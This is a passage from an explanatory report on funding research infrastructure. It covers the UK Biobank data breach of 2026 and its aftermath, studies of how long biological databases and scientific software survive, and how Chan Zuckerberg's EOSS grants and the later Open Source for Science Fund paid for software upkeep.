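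These checks have never excluded many people. Conroy and colleagues, who mostly worked for UK Biobank, report that it approved 99% of applications that asked only for data. At first, researchers had to name a specific question and justify each item they requested. UK Biobank relaxed this rule once it had genetic data on all its participants, because geneticists often search the whole genome without knowing what they will find. The wait for data after applying fell from 69 weeks in 2013 to 24 weeks by the end of 2018. By then, about a third of research groups were requesting the entire core dataset, so a single careless group could expose far more than before.

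UK Biobank is much stricter with blood and other samples, which run out. It prefers to test every volunteer's sample at once and share the results, since any number of researchers can use those.

### Why nobody goes first

The scientists who built UK Biobank have to apply for its data like everyone else, and so do researchers at the MRC. The MRC and Wellcome wanted equal access from the beginning. The volunteers also consented to academic and commercial researchers, in Britain and abroad, using the data on the same terms.

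Outsiders who want data from a health study often have to collaborate with the team that set it up. This rewards the team for years of recruiting volunteers, but also lets it decide who can test its conclusions. UK Biobank did not require outsiders to collaborate, and it got far more users. By 2019 more than 10,000 researchers had registered, about three-quarters of them outside Britain. AP reported in 2026 that more than 18,000 papers had cited its data.

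UK Biobank gives companies that pay for an enhancement a nine-month head start, but only on the data they paid for. The Sky Survey gives its member universities a year. The biotechnology company Regeneron led a group of firms that sequenced the protein-coding part of every volunteer's DNA on these UK Biobank terms. The firms got data they wanted for drug research, and other scientists later got the same data without raising the money for it.

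However, equal access prevents UK Biobank from selling membership as the Sky Survey does, because it cannot offer members early access to the main dataset. It has to pay for its upkeep with grants, gifts and fees.

### From downloads to a shared platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it sent them copies of the data. This became impractical as the files grew. In September 2019 Wellcome granted £20m for a platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading them. According to the grant application, reproduced in 360Giving's *UK Biobank*, the data would exceed 15 petabytes by 2025, about as much as 15,000 one-terabyte laptops can hold.

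The UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform opened in 2021. Researchers log in, rent computing power and run their programs on servers in Britain. Whole genome sequences have never left the platform, but researchers could download most other data for three more years.

Wellcome's grant was for five years, after which the platform was to become "financially self-sustaining through access charges". It is still not self-sustaining, although users' access charges may cover much of the cost. In the second half of 2024, before the five years were up, Wellcome made another grant towards the platform supplier's extra costs, computing credits for researchers and a system for checking downloads. The cloud company was still donating storage in 2025–26.

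The original grant came to about £4m a year, or £200 for each of 20,000 researchers. Many laboratories could afford that, but charging everyone the same amount would end the discounts for students and poorer countries. Keeping those discounts would mean charging other users more.

In 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would have to use the platform. It marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but let existing projects keep their copies until their contracts ended. Some researchers who study scans objected because the platform lacked the software they needed, so UK Biobank granted exemptions.

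Researchers still had to download their results to publish them, and no system checked what those downloads contained. Someone could alter a file of volunteers' records and download it as "results", although training and the contract prohibited this.

### What happened in April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank already paid a company to watch the internet for leaks, but its own checks had not found the listings.

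UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings on Alibaba that mentioned the resource. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer data on individual volunteers, and one of those described records for all 500,000. UK Biobank told the government on 20 April, and Alibaba removed the listings. On 23 April the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament about them, and UK Biobank closed its own platform to everyone.

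Murray said that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. The board review gives a different account of at least two of the listings:

| Listing | What UK Biobank's investigators traced |
|---|---|
| First | A postgraduate who was not registered on a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital used a colleague's login to export data |
| Second | A screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The dataset on offer matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |
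| Third | A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital, also unregistered, exported data through a registered researcher's account |

The three institutions in the minister's statement were the Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals. UK Biobank has banned all three and Tongji. It had legitimately given data to approved projects, but the first and third exports broke the contract. These explanations come mainly from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not check them independently. Nobody has explained how the screenshot in the second listing left the Beijing project.

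UK Biobank and the government believe that nobody bought the data. But a company working for UK Biobank obtained real records from the seller behind the third listing, so at least one seller could supply the data. Xianyu does not carry the files, and removing a listing does not delete the seller's copy.

The board did not hear about the breach until a week after the email, and many volunteers learned of it from the news. UK Biobank then wrote to about 425,000 volunteers. By 22 May, only 158 of them, about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Withdrawing stops future research on a volunteer's data but cannot bring back a copy that someone has already taken.

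UK Biobank reported the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. The regulator sent questions and began a separate inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed a crime. The June review mentions no findings from either.

### Recalling copies and reopening

The review made nine recommendations, and the board accepted all of them. They include telling the board about an incident within 24 hours, setting up a security team, checking every file that leaves the platform, and removing, as far as possible, copies that researchers downloaded in earlier years. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, reported the plan the same week.

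Before it began requiring researchers to use its online platform in 2024, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies when their contracts ended, and around 200 more had exemptions from the platform rule.

Researchers have also published data by accident. Journals often require them to post their computer code, and some have uploaded volunteers' records along with it to public sites such as GitHub. Anyone can then copy the records before UK Biobank notices. If the data never leave the platform, researchers have no copy to upload by mistake.

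The contract lets UK Biobank audit institutions, but an auditor can't prove that no copy remains on a forgotten hard drive. UK Biobank has more power over researchers who want access again. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told researchers in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that it will readmit only those whose institutions have confirmed that they deleted data from finished projects. That is a strong incentive for a university with ten active projects, but not for one that no longer wants to use the data.

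UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May, then in September. On 22 October Collins said that an outside security company had approved it but the government and the bodies that supply health records still had to agree. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to discuss a "staged reopening".

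Returning researchers will not be able to download results at first. UK Biobank plans to check a limited number of files by hand after that, and to have an automated system by early 2027. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that users will need a second proof of identity to log in, and the platform will log them out after 15 minutes of inactivity.

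### What vetting and contracts can prevent

UK Biobank had based its rules on the "Five Safes", a British framework that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the government used the same framework in its June guidance. UK Biobank applied the fifth part, safe outputs, by reviewing researchers' publications, but reading a finished paper does not reveal whether one of its authors also downloaded 500,000 medical records.

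Vetting keeps out people with no research post and projects with no health purpose. It would not have stopped the two exports that the hospitals explained, because neither of the people responsible had applied for access. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful, but a registered researcher can still log in for a colleague.

UK Biobank could have refused all applications from China, but someone could use a borrowed login in any country. A ban would also have cut off many honest researchers, including, it seems, the one who reported the listings.

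Contracts work best on institutions that have something to lose. A hospital that may lose its access has a reason to watch how its staff use their accounts, but a temporary employee who expects to leave soon has much less reason to care about losing access. UK Biobank also weakened its contract by letting hundreds of institutions miss the deletion deadline without losing any access.

### What limits on export can prevent, and their cost

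A check on every outgoing file would probably have stopped the exports from the platform. The review's claim that such a breach "should no longer be possible" once the check is in place is too confident, because a user can still photograph a screen. But photographing 500,000 records would take a very long time, so the check would make a leak much smaller.

Checking files before release is hard because many fall between a table of average blood pressure by age, which is safe, and a table with one row per volunteer, which is not. An AI model trained on the records is especially hard to check because, according to the review, someone might prompt it to reproduce them.

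UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At an illustrative £50,000 each, 80 staff would cost £4m a year, about two-thirds of the average yearly core funding. This helps explain why UK Biobank chose to develop an automated system instead. Elena Simperl, a professor at King's College London, told AP that the upkeep of such projects is treated as an "afterthought".

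UK Biobank knew before the breach that it could not check downloads. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England not to give researchers family doctors' records through the platform until it could. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) says those records should double the number of known cases of conditions such as arthritis and dementia. Hospital diagnoses are also sensitive, but they stayed on the platform without the same protection. UK Biobank could have hired a smaller team in 2024 to check the largest and most suspicious files while it developed the automated system.

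That would have slowed some researchers down, but the closure stopped more than 20,000. UK Biobank shut off analyses that were still running, and students told it they might miss thesis deadlines. It has promised every project six more months, but that does not help researchers whose salaries ran out in the meantime. If each researcher normally spends a tenth of their time on the data, together they lose about 1,000 years of work in six months without access.

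Some research doesn't need access to individual records. Geneticists have already published summary statistics for thousands of traits, which show how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a trait across a study's participants. Anyone can download these, and UK Biobank could reduce the demand for individual records by producing more of them itself. Researchers who want to train a model on brain scans will still need the scans, so the platform's software has to be good enough that they don't ask for an exemption.

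## Why is maintenance harder to fund than new work?

UK Biobank's later private donors paid for second scans and extra research capacity, but not for storing samples or serving researchers. People often blame choices like this on a "bias towards novelty", which can mean either that funders would rather start a project than keep an old one going, or that they prefer unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones.

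A funder could like new projects but dislike novel ideas, since a new database can be conventional and keeping an old one usable may take an untried idea. The evidence that funders like new projects is mostly indirect, and an experiment on the claim that they dislike novel ideas found the opposite.

### Why upkeep loses out

Grants are short, so the people who run a database have to keep applying for funding, often in competition with scientists who promise new discoveries. Agencies commonly ask reviewers how innovative a proposal is, which favours developing a new method over keeping records accurate for another five years.

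People who start a database also get more credit than those who maintain it. The journal *Nucleic Acids Research* publishes a yearly issue on biological databases, which Imker (2020), in *Who Bears the Burden of Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases?*, calls a prestigious place to announce a new database. The journal also accepts articles about updates, but the volunteers who supply and check the records often get no credit.

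Successful maintenance produces few visible results. Sean Eddy's team at Harvard wrote software that scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. How much research relies on this software is hard to quantify, according to Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, writes in *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* that database managers also struggle to track use in ways that persuade funders.

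The benefits of maintenance become obvious when something breaks. One expert looked after the Neptune database of marine microfossils, with funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. Then a cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum cut off access to it. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) blames the museum's weak safeguards on a lack of money and technical staff. The attack also affected other databases that had taken data from Neptune, because their users could no longer trace those records to the source.

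### How many databases and programs survive

*Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed 326 databases for 18 years. By the end, more than 60% were dead and another 14% were archives that nobody updated. Most of the survivors were important to their institution's main work and had core support from it. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 5% of the remaining databases died each year.

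*A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases* (Friedrichs and Königs, 2023) found that about 75% of 2,025 databases were still online. This conflicts less than it appears to with the result from Attwood and colleagues, who followed one group of databases for 18 years, because the later study included databases that were only a few years old. If 5% of the remaining databases went offline each year, 77% would still be running after five years.

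A working website may also contain stale data. *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* reports that, of 266 relevant databases people could still open, only 139 were up to date in 2017.

Databases with no government body behind them seem to disappear faster. Dowding and colleagues examined 118 community-run databases in palaeontology and related sciences, excluding any that belonged to state museums or geological surveys. Nearly half became inactive within five years, and fewer than 15% lasted ten. (The abstract gives a milder figure of about 85% lasting less than 15 years.) Losses peaked after five, 15 and 25 years, and the researchers link the first peak to five-year grants, which fits the explanation about short grants. But they dated a database's end from its last update or publication, so some databases counted as lost may have been finished.

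Scientific software lasts longer than its reputation suggests. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, used a language model to identify 18,247 scientific projects among public code repositories, after filtering out those with little activity. They counted 64% of the projects as abandoned, meaning that nobody had changed the code in the last six months of the study. Within a 15-year window, projects lasted 6.4 years on average, with code for a particular publication lasting 3.9 years and general scientific infrastructure lasting 7.4.

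They then compared these projects with 36,494 non-scientific ones of similar size and age. The scientific projects had an 8% lower risk of abandonment. Scientists may neglect their software, but apparently no more than other open-source programmers do. Under the six-month rule, a finished library that still works also counts as abandoned.

None of these studies observed a funder choosing between an old project and a new one. A database can close because its founder retired, few people used it or a rival was better. Michael Galperin, who compiled the *Nucleic Acids Research* list, thought that useful databases usually survive, even if they have to change funders or institutions. The Digital Curation Centre quotes him alongside an early count in which the list had lost only 98 databases, about 8%.

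Imker cites a 1998 observation that it is easier to get money to create a database than to maintain one. Many database managers would agree, but a proper test would compare the success rates of applications to create and to maintain equally valuable databases.

### How reviewers treat novel ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 150 proposals on hormone-related disease to 142 reviewers. Each reviewer scored about 15 proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

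A librarian gave each proposal a set of standard subject keywords. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature, then ranked the proposals by this share. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its share would be 50%.

The most novel proposal had a predicted score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. This estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because full information was available only for applicants from the host university. It also simplifies the pattern, since a little novelty raised scores and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop.

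The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. They adjusted for factors including topic, length and the author's publication record, but could not rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average. The competition also asked for research hypotheses, so its results don't show how reviewers would treat a request to fund maintenance.

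If funders prefer new projects and reviewers mark down unusual ideas, the easiest thing to fund is a new project based on a familiar idea, such as another database similar to the last one. Dowding and colleagues complain that palaeontologists keep creating separate databases that are too small or too isolated to last.

### What is known about foundations

Most of the evidence on who pays for upkeep concerns governments. Imker identified the funders of 63 databases that had lasted more than 15 years. Governments funded 59 of them and were the only funders of 34. Philanthropies funded 12 and were the only funders of two. Twenty-four databases (38%) named only one funder.

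This does not show that foundations avoid maintenance. They have far less money than governments, so they would appear less often as funders even if they were just as willing to fund maintenance. Imker also studied only databases that were still open, so she cannot say who stopped paying for the ones that closed.

The four funders have mixed records on paying for maintenance. Sloan gave far less for the sky survey's archive than for new observations, but Wellcome has helped to pay UK Biobank's core costs, and CZI has paid for the upkeep of existing scientific software. The Earth BioGenome Project's *Funding and Sustainability* says that foundations often provide flexible money for exploratory work that comes before government programmes or complements them. Sloan's president describes her foundation's role similarly. A foundation that sees itself this way will tend to expect the government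 to pay for upkeep later.

The idea that foundations neglect maintenance for the same reasons as public agencies is therefore mostly an inference. The inference is reasonable where foundations use the same short grants and academic reviewers, but a foundation's board can change its rules much more easily than a public agency can.

Expecting the government to take over is also risky. The coalition has designated 52 biological databases as core resources for the world's scientists. US federal agencies help pay for 32 of them, and the coalition estimates that this money is the main or a critical source of funding for 26. After US policy changed in 2025, some managers launched emergency appeals or froze their updates.

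FlyBase, which collects information on fruit fly genes, lost the US funding that paid its curators in Cambridge. It asked laboratories for $250 a year for each person working on flies, and warned that without regular contributions the database would no longer be updated. *Sustainability During Instability* (Imker, 2025) studied nine long-standing databases and found that the changes in US funding were already diverting effort from their normal work.

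Those cuts affected new research as well as upkeep, so they are poor evidence of a bias against maintenance. Eddy, who lost his federal grant in 2025 and had to lay off almost all of his staff, is one of thousands of American researchers still dealing with the damage from that year. Governments can also budget for upkeep directly. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the European Commission has set aside money to maintain and curate biological databases, including €30m for UniProt, a catalogue of proteins.

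### When a maintainer is worth the money

Suppose a free software library saves 10,000 users five hours each a year. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $2.5m. Hiring a maintainer for $200,000 a year is worthwhile if neglect would destroy more than 8% of that value.

If *N* users each save *h* hours worth *w* dollars an hour, and would lose a share *d* of that value without a maintainer, then a maintainer who costs *c* dollars is worth hiring when *d* × *N* × *h* × *w* is greater than *c*. The share *d* is small if volunteers would fix most of the bugs anyway.

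Alternatives to the library matter as much as the number of users. If everyone could switch to a rival library and keep 80% of the benefit, only $500,000 a year would be at risk, and the threshold would rise to 40%. A funder should also compare the maintainer with its other grants. If those return $3 for every dollar, the maintainer has to prevent $600,000 of losses, or 24% of the library's value, to be as good a use of the money.

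Neglect can look cheaper than it is when a funder considers only a single year. Suppose the library's annual value to users falls each year by 5% of its original level as other software changes around it. In the first year users lose $125,000, which is less than the maintainer's salary, so a board that looks only one year ahead would decline to pay. By the fifth year the annual loss is $625,000. Over the five years, users lose $1.875m, while a maintainer would have cost $1m.

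Dowding and colleagues use replacement cost instead, estimating that the samples and collections recorded in three palaeontology databases would cost about $3.6bn to replace. This is a strong argument for keeping several copies, which is cheap, but it does not measure how much a curator adds each year. Neglected records can survive if a copy exists elsewhere, and palaeontologists are using outside copies of the Neptune database to help recover it.

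### When to stop

The best argument against funding maintenance automatically is that it can keep people using a tool after a better one becomes possible. The maintainer fixes enough bugs that nobody has to switch, and students learn the old tool because their supervisors use it. Anyone who builds a replacement starts with no users and has to compete for the same money. Malviya Thakur and colleagues warn that funders risk "propping up poor quality software" that later fails as its faults accumulate. Paying the $200,000-a-year maintainer for ten years would cost $2m, which might have paid for a better library.

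Closing a database is sometimes reasonable. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* lists 79 databases, 26 of which were completely unavailable. Some had closed because another database did the same job, though in many cases the information was lost.

A funder deciding whether to renew can start by asking what would happen if updates stopped tomorrow. A finished mathematical routine might keep working for years, but a database of gene names would slowly become misleading. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* calls neglected databases "zombie databases". If stopping updates would do little harm, the funder need only pay to store the resource.

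The number of users limits how much maintenance can be worth. With 800 users instead of 10,000, the library saves $200,000 a year, so a full-time maintainer could not pay off even if neglect would wipe out all of those savings. The funder should also count the other programs that rely on the library, because their users may never have heard of it. Asking users to pay is a less reliable way to measure value, because laboratories that value FlyBase may still hope that others will contribute.

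Switching also has a cost. If each of the 10,000 users needed ten hours to learn a replacement, switching would cost $5m, as much as 25 years of the maintainer's salary. If each needed one hour, it would cost $500,000, and a moderately better replacement could soon justify that.

Merging is sometimes better than renewal or closure. Neotoma, a database of fossils and past environments, is absorbing 34 smaller databases, which can then share its software. Funders have proposed something similar for the databases that each cover one well-studied species, such as the fruit fly. Oliver and colleagues (2016) defended those databases because research on such species explains mechanisms that humans share. That is a good reason to keep the information and the expert curators, but the databases may not all need separate websites.

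Fixed review dates make it easier for funders to end support. The US National Science Foundation's Geoinformatics programme gives a new database three years to build up, then up to ten years of support through competitive awards of three or four years each. If support ends, the database has three more years to wind down.

*Creating a specialist protein resource network* records the biologist Gert Vriend's advice that nobody should start a database unless they can maintain it for at least ten years. Few people on a five-year grant can promise that, and some experiments are worth trying anyway. A funder could pay for a short trial and ask for a ten-year plan only once other scientists begin to depend on the database.

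## How did Chan Zuckerberg fund the upkeep of scientific software?

In 2019 CZI began funding the maintenance of existing scientific software, which most funders would not support. Its programme, Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS), made grants in six cycles, the last jointly with Wellcome and the Kavli Foundation. The same team now runs a successor, the Open Source for Science Fund.

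### Popular software with no budget

Scientific software often starts as part of a research grant. A doctoral student writes it to answer one question, other laboratories start using it, and then the grant ends and the student leaves. In *Five years of supporting open source software*, a talk to CZI's grantees, Strasser and Hertweck (2024) say that money is especially scarce once software is no longer tied to the research that produced it. By then the software may have thousands of users, who send bug reports to whoever is still willing to read them.

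NumPy, the Python library for fast arithmetic, depends on OpenBLAS, a free library for matrix multiplication and other linear algebra. Few NumPy users know OpenBLAS exists. In *A new grant for NumPy and OpenBLAS!*, Gommers (2019) asks readers to imagine these calculations running 20 times slower. Over the previous two years, Martin Kroeker had made more than ten times as many changes to OpenBLAS as the next most active contributor. SciPy and Matplotlib, which give Python programmers scientific algorithms and charts, had never received a significant grant.

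Gommers, who led NumPy's application to CZI, says that most funders wanted new features and often explicitly ruled out maintenance or community work.

### What CZI would pay for

The first call for applications, CZI's *Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS)* (2019), offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 for one year. Universities, companies and non-profits could apply from any country that US sanctions allowed. CZI did not make grants to individuals, so volunteers with no legal organisation behind them could use a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages money for a project. NumFOCUS, a non-profit that does this for NumPy, sponsored six of the 32 projects that won grants in the first cycle.

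The software had to matter to biomedical research. It could be a specialised tool, such as a program for analysing microscope images, or a general library that biologists relied on, like NumPy. Physicists use NumPy too, so CZI's money also helped fields CZI had no plan to fund.

Grantees could spend the money on salaries for programmers, technical writers, project managers, or people who recruit and train contributors. They could also pay for cloud computing, events, and joint work between projects that depend on each other. CZI capped overheads at 15% of direct costs.

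Outside experts reviewed the applications, and CZI's staff made the final decisions. The reviewers considered how much science depended on the software, how well its developers ran the project, and whether the plan was realistic. They could look at the number of users and citations, how quickly the team dealt with reported faults, and how much help came from outside the core team. They also asked how the applicants would sustain the work after the grant, though volunteer projects have few options besides finding more volunteers or another grant.

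CZI held annual meetings for its grantees and paid for their travel. The community was still active more than a year after the last awards. The notes in *Scaling Strategies for Open Source Scientific Projects* (EOSS OM Community Calls, 2025) advise maintainers to accommodate different time zones and to find well-connected people who can help a community grow.

From the fourth cycle, CZI made two-year grants and asked for a short letter of intent before a full proposal, according to its *EOSS 4 Combined RFA Packet* (2021). The average grant rose from $156,000 in the first cycle to $317,000 in the fourth. The amount per year stayed about the same, but a project could now offer someone a two-year job. CZI also gave 14 earlier grantees a total of $4.9m to recruit and keep contributors from under-represented groups (*CZI Awards $16 Million for Foundational Open Source Software Tools*).

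### NumPy's grants

The NumPy and OpenBLAS teams applied together in 2019, and CZI awarded them $195,000, 80% of what they had requested. They reduced their plans to fit, including by cutting the number of beginner tutorials from five to three (Gommers, 2019, *Proposal NumPy & OpenBLAS for Chan Zuckerberg Initiative EOSS 2019 round 1*).

OpenBLAS received $55,000, mostly to pay Kroeker. The other $140,000 went to NumPy, to pay for some of Gommers's time and for a technical writer and a web designer at Quansight, a software company.

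Gommers decided against spending NumPy's share on programming. The Berkeley Institute for Data Science had earlier received about ten times as much for NumPy and spent most of it on technical work. He estimated that this work had sped up development by 25% to 30%, so another $140,000 of programming would have added about 3%. He thought that better documentation, a new website and mentoring might attract people who would keep contributing after the grant ended. This was a sensible way to use one year of funding on a permanent problem, although many volunteers also stop contributing.

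A year later NumPy had its new website and teams to maintain the site and the documentation. Kroeker had worked on faults that appear when OpenBLAS runs several calculations at once, and on its support for newer processors. Mendonça (2020), in *A second CZI grant for NumPy and OpenBLAS*, says this activity attracted several new contributors. She had worked on the first grant and led the second.

That second grant, worth $140,000, began in January 2021 and paid Mendonça, Kroeker and Pearu Peterson to work part-time for a year. Peterson had created F2py, the part of NumPy that lets Python programs use code written in Fortran, an older language still popular in scientific computing. Nobody had worked on F2py steadily for years. It did not support many features of modern Fortran, and new bugs had appeared because developers had little time for testing. Peterson's job was to clear the backlog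 and bring F2py up to date.

Mendonça later led another EOSS grant, which NumPy shared with SciPy, Matplotlib and the data-analysis library pandas, to bring in and keep people from marginalised groups. CZI usually followed one NumPy grant with another. The documentation team continued after its first grant ended, but the second began only a month later, so nobody found out how much the team would have done unpaid.

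### How many grants there were

CZI made its last EOSS awards in 2024. The programme spent $58m on more than 230 software projects over six cycles, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). CZI's database, *Essential Open Source Software for Science*, has only 195 entries because it lists awards rather than projects. One award can cover several projects, as one did for NumPy and OpenBLAS, and one project can win several awards. DeepLabCut, which tracks animals' movements in video, won at least five.

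Strasser and Hertweck also count 195 awards, but give a different total, $53m. Awards from Wellcome and Kavli may account for much of the difference. The database marks at least nine awards as theirs, which would come to $3.6m at the maximum of $400,000 each.

CZI's 2024 review of the programme, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, reports 193 grants and $51.8m for the first five cycles. That grant count must be too high, since more than 20 of the 195 awards belong to the sixth cycle. CZI's summary of the review, *How open source software is transforming biomedicine*, reports 193 grants for all six cycles, which is much closer to 195.

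### What the 2024 review found

CZI's staff evaluated EOSS using a survey of grantees, the grantees' own reports, the projects' development practices, and mentions of the software in scientific papers. Of the grantees who responded to the survey, 95% said EOSS had been very or extremely important to their project's success, and 85% said the same about its support for their main maintainers. Nearly half of the funded proposals led to work with another open-source project.

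The maintainers generally felt able to handle technical problems. They wanted more help with managing projects, building a community of contributors and planning for the future, which supports CZI's decision to pay for more than programming. NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, hired a community manager. PsychoPy, a tool for running psychology experiments, used its grant to keep going until its own revenue could support it.

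The review also reported that the demographics of the people leading the grants did not change from one cycle to the next, even though more than half of the funded projects said the money had been key to their work on diversity.

Grantees had a reason to praise the programme, since many would want to apply again. When Strasser and Hertweck presented the results, they told the audience, "Our ability to fund you is only as strong as the stories you share". That would not encourage anyone to report that a grant had made little difference.

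Mentions in papers don't depend on grantees' opinions, but they do reflect how popular the software already was, and CZI chose projects partly for their popularity. Mentions of ImageJ and Fiji, two related programs for analysing images, rose from just under 10,000 in 2013 to nearly 100,000 in 2022, but the first EOSS grants began only in December 2019. CZI also notes that the developers of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used six of the funded tools, including NumPy. Because NumPy was already essential to scientific computing before CZI funded it, its use in AlphaFold is a good argument for maintaining such software but weak evidence about what the grants changed.

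The main gap is the lack of a comparison group. CZI could have formed one from rejected applicants, because its 2019 rules allowed it to publish combined data on applicants' projects. It could have compared projects that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, checking two years later which were fixing faults faster and which had lost their maintainers. One cycle would have included too few projects for a firm answer, but six might have given a useful one.

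There seems to be no independent evaluation either. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) names EOSS as one of the few sources of money for maintenance, but it surveyed developers in a US cancer-research programme about how they measure their software's impact. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that infrastructure projects last longer than other scientific software, and they see their results as some evidence that investing in such software is worthwhile, but they did not study CZI's grants.

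### Sharing the sixth cycle

CZI ran the sixth cycle with Wellcome and the Kavli Foundation, a US funder of basic science. The call, *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 6)* (2023), offered between $100,000 and $400,000 over two years and described the three as equal partners. Applicants sent one proposal through CZI's website for all three funders to consider. After choosing the winners, the funders divided them by subject and by their own goals. For example, Kavli funded DeepLabCut and a program for simulating nerve cells, while Wellcome funded a project to help African scientists build AI tools for medical images.

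This saved applicants from writing three proposals and let each funder keep control of its own money, but each funder also kept its own legal rules. A company, or a project that used a fiscal sponsor, might be eligible for money from only one or two of them, and winners learned only after selection which funder's conditions they had to meet. A pooled fund, in which several donors pay for a single grant programme with one staff and review process, avoids some of these problems.

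### The Open Source for Science Fund

Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that sets up and runs funds for donors, launched the Open Source for Science Fund in May 2026. The first $20m came from Wellcome and Biohub, which was by then the main philanthropy of CZI's founders. Kavli and the Research Software Alliance also support the fund.

Renaissance Philanthropy says that the team behind EOSS designed and built the fund. The fund's director, Dario Taraborelli, helped start EOSS in 2019. Neil Chue Hong, who runs Britain's Software Sustainability Institute, sits on its advisory board (Barclay, 2026, *Announcing the Open Source for Science Fund*). The staff already know many of the projects likely to apply, so they shouldn't have to spend donors' money learning the field again.

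The first call, for life-sciences software, offered up to $250,000 for specialised tools and up to $1m for widely used libraries and work across several projects. Research Software Kent's *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026) notes that grants last two years and that organisations anywhere in the world could apply.

The priorities have shifted since 2019. The fund now favours software that works well with AI systems, and Research Connect's *Open Source for the Life Sciences (OS4LS)* says proposals should address a clear technical challenge and have the core maintainers' support. Requiring the maintainers' support is a good safeguard, because they have to look after any new feature after the grant ends. But the requirement for a technical challenge might have hurt NumPy's 2019 proposal, which was mostly about a website, documentation and governance, although the fund does accept plans to fix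 "community bottlenecks" in specialised tools.

In November 2026 the fund announced its first 18 awards, worth $10.1m over two years (*Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026)). They are much larger than most EOSS grants:

| Programme and cycle | Grants | Total | Length | Average per grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOSS, first | 32 | $5.0m | 1 year | $156,000 |
| EOSS, second | 23 | $3.8m | 1 year | $165,000 |
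| EOSS, third | 17 | $3.0m | 1 year | $176,000 |
| EOSS, fourth (main grants) | 35 | $11.1m | 2 years | $159,000 |
| Open Source for Science Fund, first | 18 | $10.1m | 2 years | $281,000 |

EOSS's $58m covered December 2019 to mid-2026, or roughly $9m a year. The new fund's first awards come to about $5m a year. If it makes a similar set of awards every year, two sets will run at once, bringing its spending to $10m a year, slightly more than EOSS's. But the $20m would not quite pay for two sets, even with no staff costs.

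The fund therefore needs more donors soon. The US National Institutes of Health's data science office joined as a supporter in October to "help chart a path for future investment" (Open Source for Science Fund, 2026). This links the fund to a much larger funder, but helping to plan investment does not commit that funder to providing money.

### Can two-year grants pay for permanent work?

A short grant can pay for work that makes later upkeep cheaper. Bioconductor, a large collection of genomics software, used a first-cycle grant to rebuild the system that tests and distributes its more than 1,700 packages. Its maintainers should benefit from the rebuild for years.

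Other costs recur. Matplotlib won awards in the first, third and fourth cycles, all under the same title, and promised to address "the maintenance backlog" in the descriptions of the first two. CZI was in effect paying a running cost in instalments, and Matplotlib had to apply again for each one.

Instalments can work if they arrive on time, and Sloan has supported its sky survey that way for decades. Software projects had a less reliable schedule. CZI expected sixth-cycle grants to start in June 2024, so a two-year grant that began on time would have ended at the end of May 2026. The new fund announced its first winners six months later. Some projects will have had savings or other grants, but a maintainer with rent to pay and an offer from a software company could not be expected to wait.

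An employer with several grants can cover some of these gaps. Quansight Labs, part of the company that employed NumPy's technical writer, took part in five fourth-cycle grants and won three more in the fifth (Rodríguez-Guerra, 2022, *Quansight Labs awarded three CZI EOSS Cycle 5 Grants*). It could in principle move a maintainer to another project when one grant ended. That would keep the maintainer employed, but the first project would still lose them, and all these grants came from the same programme.

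Permanent funding would reach far fewer projects. If a maintainer costs $200,000 a year, $20m pays for 50 of them for two years. An endowment of the same size that spends 4% a year would pay for four indefinitely. With so many neglected libraries, spending the money quickly is reasonable, as long as the donors expect the same projects to need funding again.

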